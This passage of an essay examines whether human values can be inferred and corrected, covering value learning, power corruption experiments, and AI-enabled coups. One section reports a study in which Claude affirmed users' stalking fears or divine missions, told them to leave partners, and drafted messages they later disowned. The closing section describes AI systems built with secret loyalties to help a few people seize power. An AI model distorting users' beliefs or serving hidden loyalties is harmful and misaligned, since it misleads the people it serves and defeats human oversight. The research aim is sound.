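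The biased answers were simulated, and the result depended heavily on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points where the model was right more than 85% of the time, but hardly improved where it was right less than 55% of the time.

The Linda problem also has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Horter and colleagues list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains as a distortion that can affect preferences, but a woman who asks a high price for her mug may really expect to miss it. If the judging model treated her price as a bias, it would be making a normative assumption on her behalf. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

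### Whether speech, brain data or shared norms can help

People can tell us what they value and which of their choices they regret, but speech is behaviour too, so we still need an assumption about how it relates to what they want. The anti-rational official would say that she cared about the town, because saying so would be the worst way to get what she wanted. Christiano's table already includes everything a person would say in reply to any question, and he still thought the problem was open.

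If we assume that people are mostly sincere and know themselves fairly well, we can learn a lot from what they say. A smoker's regret, or a gym-goer's request for a commitment, is evidence that we can't get from cigarette sales or attendance records. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's opinions of their own values and rationality can change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. We would need a further assumption to decide which of a person's statements to believe.

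Brain data could show how someone reached a decision, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that she will probably lose. She acts the same way in both cases but reaches her decision by different steps.

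If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she had made, though we would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" really stood for that. Brains have no such labels. A scanner could show that one process had prevailed over another without showing which one expressed her values. Steinhardt and Evans raise a similar question about a pilot who instinctively hits back at an attacker. Neuroscientists might be able to trace the reflex in detail, but we would still have to decide whether it is evidence about his values.

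Brain data could still rule out some explanations. If researchers found that the official's brain predicted harm to the town and that this prediction reliably stopped her from approving a treatment, it would be hard to argue that she was indifferent and only following a fixed list of responses. But they would first have to show that the brain activity was a prediction of harm, probably by comparing it with what she did and said.

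Shared human norms are the most promising source of the missing assumption. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. An AI could learn to imitate people's judgements, as Evans's program partly did. Language models may already have learned many of these judgements from human writing, and Horter and colleagues relied on this when they used a language model to detect bias.

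These norms would easily rule out the anti-rational official, but they help less where people disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People within one country also disagree about Allais's gambles. An AI that had learned from both Browning and Goldhagen would still have to decide when to believe a killer who said he had been reluctant.

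## How much of the human safety problem remains

If we assume that people usually choose better by their own standards when they know more, we can use the correction test to sort the failures that worried Dai and Ngo. Some look mostly like errors, while others would remain even if we corrected a person's beliefs, reasoning, willpower and execution.

| Alleged failure | Component most likely at fault | Repair | What survives it |
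|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar moral situations | Beliefs, if facts are missing; otherwise perhaps none | Supply the facts and time to think | Questions on which the person has no settled values |
| False but compelling arguments | Beliefs and reasoning | Show the person the flaw before they act | People who wanted the conclusion anyway |
| Corruption by power | Values or will, and partly attention | Remind leaders of their own standards, and limit what they can take | Leaders who know the standard and break it |
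| Careless use of technology | Beliefs, reasoning and execution | Forecasts, checks and delays | People who understand the risk and accept it because others will bear it |
| Malice | Values | None of the four repairs; other people can only block the act | Nearly all of it |
| Drift over very long times | Possibly none at any single step | Preserve earlier values, or review each change | Disagreement about which changes are improvements |

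Carelessness should be the easiest of these to fix. Shah, restating Dai's concern, imagined people getting so excited about new technologies that they developed them without thinking seriously about the consequences. Such people don't want bad consequences, so a good forecast from an AI would often be enough to stop them. It would not stop a developer who expected to keep the profits while strangers bore the risk.

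### Whether reasoning can catch bad intuitions

Shah's main objection to Dai in 2018 was that explicit reasoning, and a sense of what they do and don't know, should help people notice when their quick moral intuitions are wrong. He did expect those intuitions to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances.

Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since we feel confused when they conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and finds arguments for it. Someone can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought this check might often protect people from manipulation by other people, but would probably fail against a much stronger manipulator. He suggested that it had already failed with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. Even people who notice their confusion may not know which choice is safe.

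Shah mostly accepted this, but pointed out that human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one people evolved in, whereas machine-learning systems can fail on inputs very similar to their training data. He added that an input that fools one deep-learning system tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several systems gives little protection. Intuition and reasoning may differ enough to avoid this problem, but neither he nor Dai had evidence about that.

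Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and he thought it much harder to deliberate correctly than to manipulate someone's values. But he asked what more there was to the analogy with machine learning, since the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed quite different for people. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his view of how common the failures were. He had previously thought of them as something like software bugs that appear only in rare cases.

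Christiano's doubt seems reasonable. A resemblance between how people and machines learn is a reason to look for failures in people, but we can't infer from it how often they occur. The experiments in which a language model argued people into conspiracy theories are more direct evidence, and in those a further conversation could undo the harm. So the compelling but false arguments Dai describes may mostly cause errors that someone can correct. That depends on people still trusting whoever corrects them, and a skilful manipulator would presumably attack that trust first.

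Shah hoped to deal with human failings by training the people who supervise an AI while it learns. Christiano answered that this would help only with the supervisors. The human safety problem mostly concerns the people who use the AI once it exists. They will want its help getting what they want, and carefully trained supervisors can't take their place.

### The game with sentient creatures

One reader thought Dai had the danger backwards, because reflection is unsafe and instinct is the safety check. For example, someone's grand theory of society may require killing a whole class of people, while they feel instinctively that the killing is wrong. Huck's sympathy for Jim was a check of this kind.

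Dai replied with his questions about the computer game full of seemingly sentient creatures. He doubted that instinct could answer those questions, but it also isn't obvious what an adviser could correct in the player's reasoning.

The player may not know whether the creatures are conscious. Dai has since written that solving the problem of AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which he calls a notoriously hard philosophical problem. But even if the player learned that the creatures were conscious and mostly happy, Dai's questions about saving and copying the game would remain, and the player would also have to decide whether to give the creatures happier lives than they would naturally have.

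Another reader tried to answer these questions with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle against irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experiences. The reader took this to mean that the player may save the game and shut it down if there is a chance of eventually resuming it, and may delete identical copies if the resources are needed elsewhere.

Dai replied with a counterexample, a universe containing only two isolated computers with one creature living in each. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so it loses nothing unique by pressing the button, and the principle seems to allow it. The reader answered that the principle was meant for real situations and didn't have to cover every imaginable one. Dai guessed that shutting down the game was probably acceptable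 only if the creatures would otherwise have more bad experiences than good ones, but he was very unsure.

Neither the reader nor the player had clearly made a mistake. The counterexample shows that the principle is incomplete, but the reader never said it was complete. Like Joe in the cafeteria, the player may have no settled preference for better reasoning to uncover. This part of the remaining problem is an absence of values rather than bad values, and it is less alarming when people can wait. A cautious player could save the game and think about the rest later. It becomes more dangerous if AI quickly confronts people with many such choices, some of them irreversible.

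### People who may not be looking for moral truth

In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai argued that many alignment researchers wrongly expect other people to resemble moral philosophers, who suspect that they are confused about morality and want to resolve that confusion through reasoning. He quoted at length from *The Status Game*, in which Will Storr claims that people use displays of morality to gain status within their group.

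If Storr is right that people's moral opinions depend on what their group rewards, correcting their beliefs and reasoning may do little to improve their values. Dai wrote that part of him was more scared of many futures in which researchers had solved alignment than of one in which an AI wiped out all biological life to make paperclips.

Some of Storr's evidence is weak. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But a woman who gives a kidney to her brother can hardly do it anonymously, and she may not be thinking about status. His historical examples are better evidence that moral opinions vary with the group, though they don't show that people adopt those opinions to gain status.

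A reader of the essay replied that people already have values, which are largely genetic and fixed, and that status games only determine which values they pretend to have. The reader thought AI could give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they wished. Dai objected that people might fill their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to lord over. The reader would ban simulating existing people without their consent, but conceded that this would not protect invented people. The reader still much preferred this outcome to one in which an AI turns everything into paperclips.

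Someone could create conscious beings in order to humiliate them without making any mistake. He could know exactly what they felt, have no rivals to fear and have all the time he wanted to reconsider. Harm that people do to impress their neighbours is easier to prevent because it may stop when the neighbours disapprove, although a person who stops for that reason still cares more about his reputation than about his victims.

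### Values that change over a very long time

Ngo's worry about running his brain for a billion years is harder to test. He might change his mind slightly each century, for reasons that seemed good at the time, and end up with values he would now find horrifying. An investigator might find no error in any one century's changes.

The investigator would have to choose between Ngo's earlier standards and his later ones to say that something had gone wrong. Always choosing the earlier standards would mean treating every abandoned prejudice as a loss. One of Storr's examples is Marie Stopes, who campaigned for birth control and also wanted to prevent people she considered unfit from having children. A technology that stopped values from drifting in her lifetime might have preserved both views. Ngo was unsure how much change to accept, though he ruled out some results, such as coming to want one's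 enemies to suffer as much as possible. He thought AI might help to reduce drift, and that the problem could perhaps wait until civilisation was stable.

Dai proposed a way to protect an AI from corruption in the people it serves. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what idealised people would conclude after reflection. These could be, for example, simulated people living together in a familiar and supportive environment where nobody could manipulate them. The AI would learn from real people in the meantime, but could stop relying on them if they became corrupted.

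Shah worried that people in a safe environment would judge unfamiliar situations badly, and said he would often put more trust in people actually facing them. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and Shah accepted this. But someone would still have to decide which people to simulate and what counted as a supportive environment, and different choices might lead to different values, as Carlsmith argued about idealised selves in general.

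### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them, or because people who already had bad values were more likely to seek power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) ruled out the second explanation by assigning power at random.

In their first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school acted as leaders, each dividing money between themselves and one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Every leader could gain 50 points at a total cost of 60 to the followers, and some could also gain 150 at a cost of 180. Leaders with one follower and no access to the larger gain took money from their followers 39% of the time, compared with 78% for leaders with three followers and access to the larger gain.

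The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a standard they had accepted. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the option that took money from followers, and the researchers told everyone this result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After the fifth decision, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after the tenth, a much more profitable way of taking money.

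Among leaders who had not endorsed taking money, 47% of those with low power never took any during the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

These leaders knew what the others considered responsible, so a false belief about that standard can't explain their behavior. But their values may have stayed the same while the temptation grew. The new option tripled what a leader could gain in a round, from 50 points to 150, and someone who wouldn't break a promise for a small sum might do so for a larger one. Leaders with extra followers could also spread the loss, taking 20 points from each of three people instead of 60 from one.

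The timing supports this explanation. Bendahan and colleagues estimated the probability that a high-power leader would take money in all five rounds of a stage. It rose from 20% to 25% when leaders got more followers, a change that could have been due to chance, and then to 39% when the profitable option appeared. If they had let leaders give up that option in advance, we could also tell how many were weak-willed. A leader who gave it up would presumably have expected to be tempted and wanted to resist.

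DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found in *Does power corrupt or enable?* that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is roughly how important being a moral person is to their idea of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and less likely to notice moral issues. It had the opposite effects on people with a strong moral identity.

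This suggests that power mostly releases aims that people already have, and that some of the harm comes from inattention, which an adviser could reduce by pointing out the moral issue. But most of Bendahan's high-power leaders knew what everyone considered responsible and still didn't do it. Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest leaders to resist power, partly because of the work on moral identity, and found that they didn't. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to think we can make power safe by choosing leaders who score well on a questionnaire.

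Power may change some people too. Bendahan and colleagues found that power had the greatest effect on leaders with high testosterone, and Mead et al. (2018) suggested that gaining power might make such people more narcissistic, particularly in feeling entitled to exploit others. We can learn little about how a ruler like Nero develops from an experiment that lasts an hour or two, because it can't show the effects of twenty years of flattery.

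In practice, it may not matter much whether power corrupts people or reveals the character they already had. If it only reveals character, careful selection could in principle find safe rulers, but nobody can be sure how a candidate will behave until the candidate has power. Limits on what a leader can do would help in either case.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in conversations with Claude

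AI assistants can also introduce errors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They counted three kinds of harm separately. A conversation could make users' beliefs less accurate, lead them to value judgements that did not reflect their own values, or lead them to act against those values.

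They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but submit a public comment written by the assistant that misrepresents her.

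The researchers could rarely see what users really valued or what they did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

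| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

The last column's figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential because the column includes conversations with only moderate potential. In the worst cases involving beliefs, Claude told users they were right that they were being stalked or had a divine mission. In those involving value judgements, it called users' partners toxic or told users to leave them, and the users accepted this. In those involving actions, users often sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them, and some later said things like "it wasn't me".

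Claude can distort users' values as well as their beliefs, but the researchers could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted might not regret the change. The researchers did report distorted value judgements in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users tended to rate the conversations containing them badly, but they rated conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs better than average, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

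The rates come from one company's consumer service, and they may be too low because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. In the sample of rated conversations, the potential for distortion increased between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users or in which users chose to give ratings. Anthropic also emphasises that users usually took an active part, asking Claude what to do or whether they were right and accepting the answer with little resistance.

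The study has a more basic limit as a way to estimate the residual. It defines distortion by comparison with the user's own values, so it would not count a cruel man as harmed if he received accurate information and a plan that suited him. The researchers also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they thought an assistant should not help with harmful aims. They therefore measured some of the errors that AI can add to people's decisions, but not how many users had bad aims to begin with.

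### Why bad aims may matter more when there are fewer errors

If AI corrects everyone's errors, well-meaning people will do less harm by mistake, but malicious people will succeed more often. For example, an assistant that can correct the official's arithmetic can also correct the arithmetic of someone planning a poisoning.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10,000 people each make one important decision, and 200 of them (2%) have bad aims. At first, the other 9,800 cause harm by mistake 10% of the time, and the 200 succeed in causing harm 10% of the time. AI then reduces the rate of harmful mistakes to 1% and raises the success rate of people with bad aims to 80%.

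| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harms by mistake | 980 | 98 |
| Deliberate harms | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 258 |
| Deliberate share of the total | 2% | 62% |

Nobody's values have changed, but bad aims now account for most of the harm. Part of the increase in their share comes from removing mistakes. If AI had given malicious people no help, there would still be 20 deliberate harms out of 118, or 17%.

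The total number of harms has fallen by about three-quarters, so people are better off with AI if, as this example assumes, every harm is equally bad. But if a deliberate harm does more than 6.3 times as much damage as a mistake, the total damage rises. Someone trying to do as much damage as possible could easily exceed that ratio.

The 2% figure is not an estimate. Up to 15.5% of players destroyed a stranger's earnings in the one-sided money-destroying games, but few of them would want to do anything worse. However, people with bad aims may be more common among those who seek power than in the general population. An AI that refused harmful requests would reduce the 80% figure, but it would no longer serve every user faithfully, and someone would have to decide what it should refuse.

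Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people could benefit in this way on a much larger scale. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, leak plans or carry them out badly. Davidson et al. argue that AI systems better than top human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace human staff with AI loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people relied on, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself. Davidson et al. think that heads of state, military officials and AI company leaders are most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that it could succeed even in an established democracy.

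A general might seize power because he falsely believed that his rivals were about to do the same, and accurate information might stop him. But if he simply wanted to rule, better information would only help him plan the coup. His AI soldiers would also shoot civilians on his orders without the hesitation that some of the men showed at Józefów.

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that would work without changing anyone's values. They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would make it harder for one person to act alone, whether that person was malicious or mistaken. But they depend partly on company leaders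 and heads of state, who would have to accept limits on their own power.
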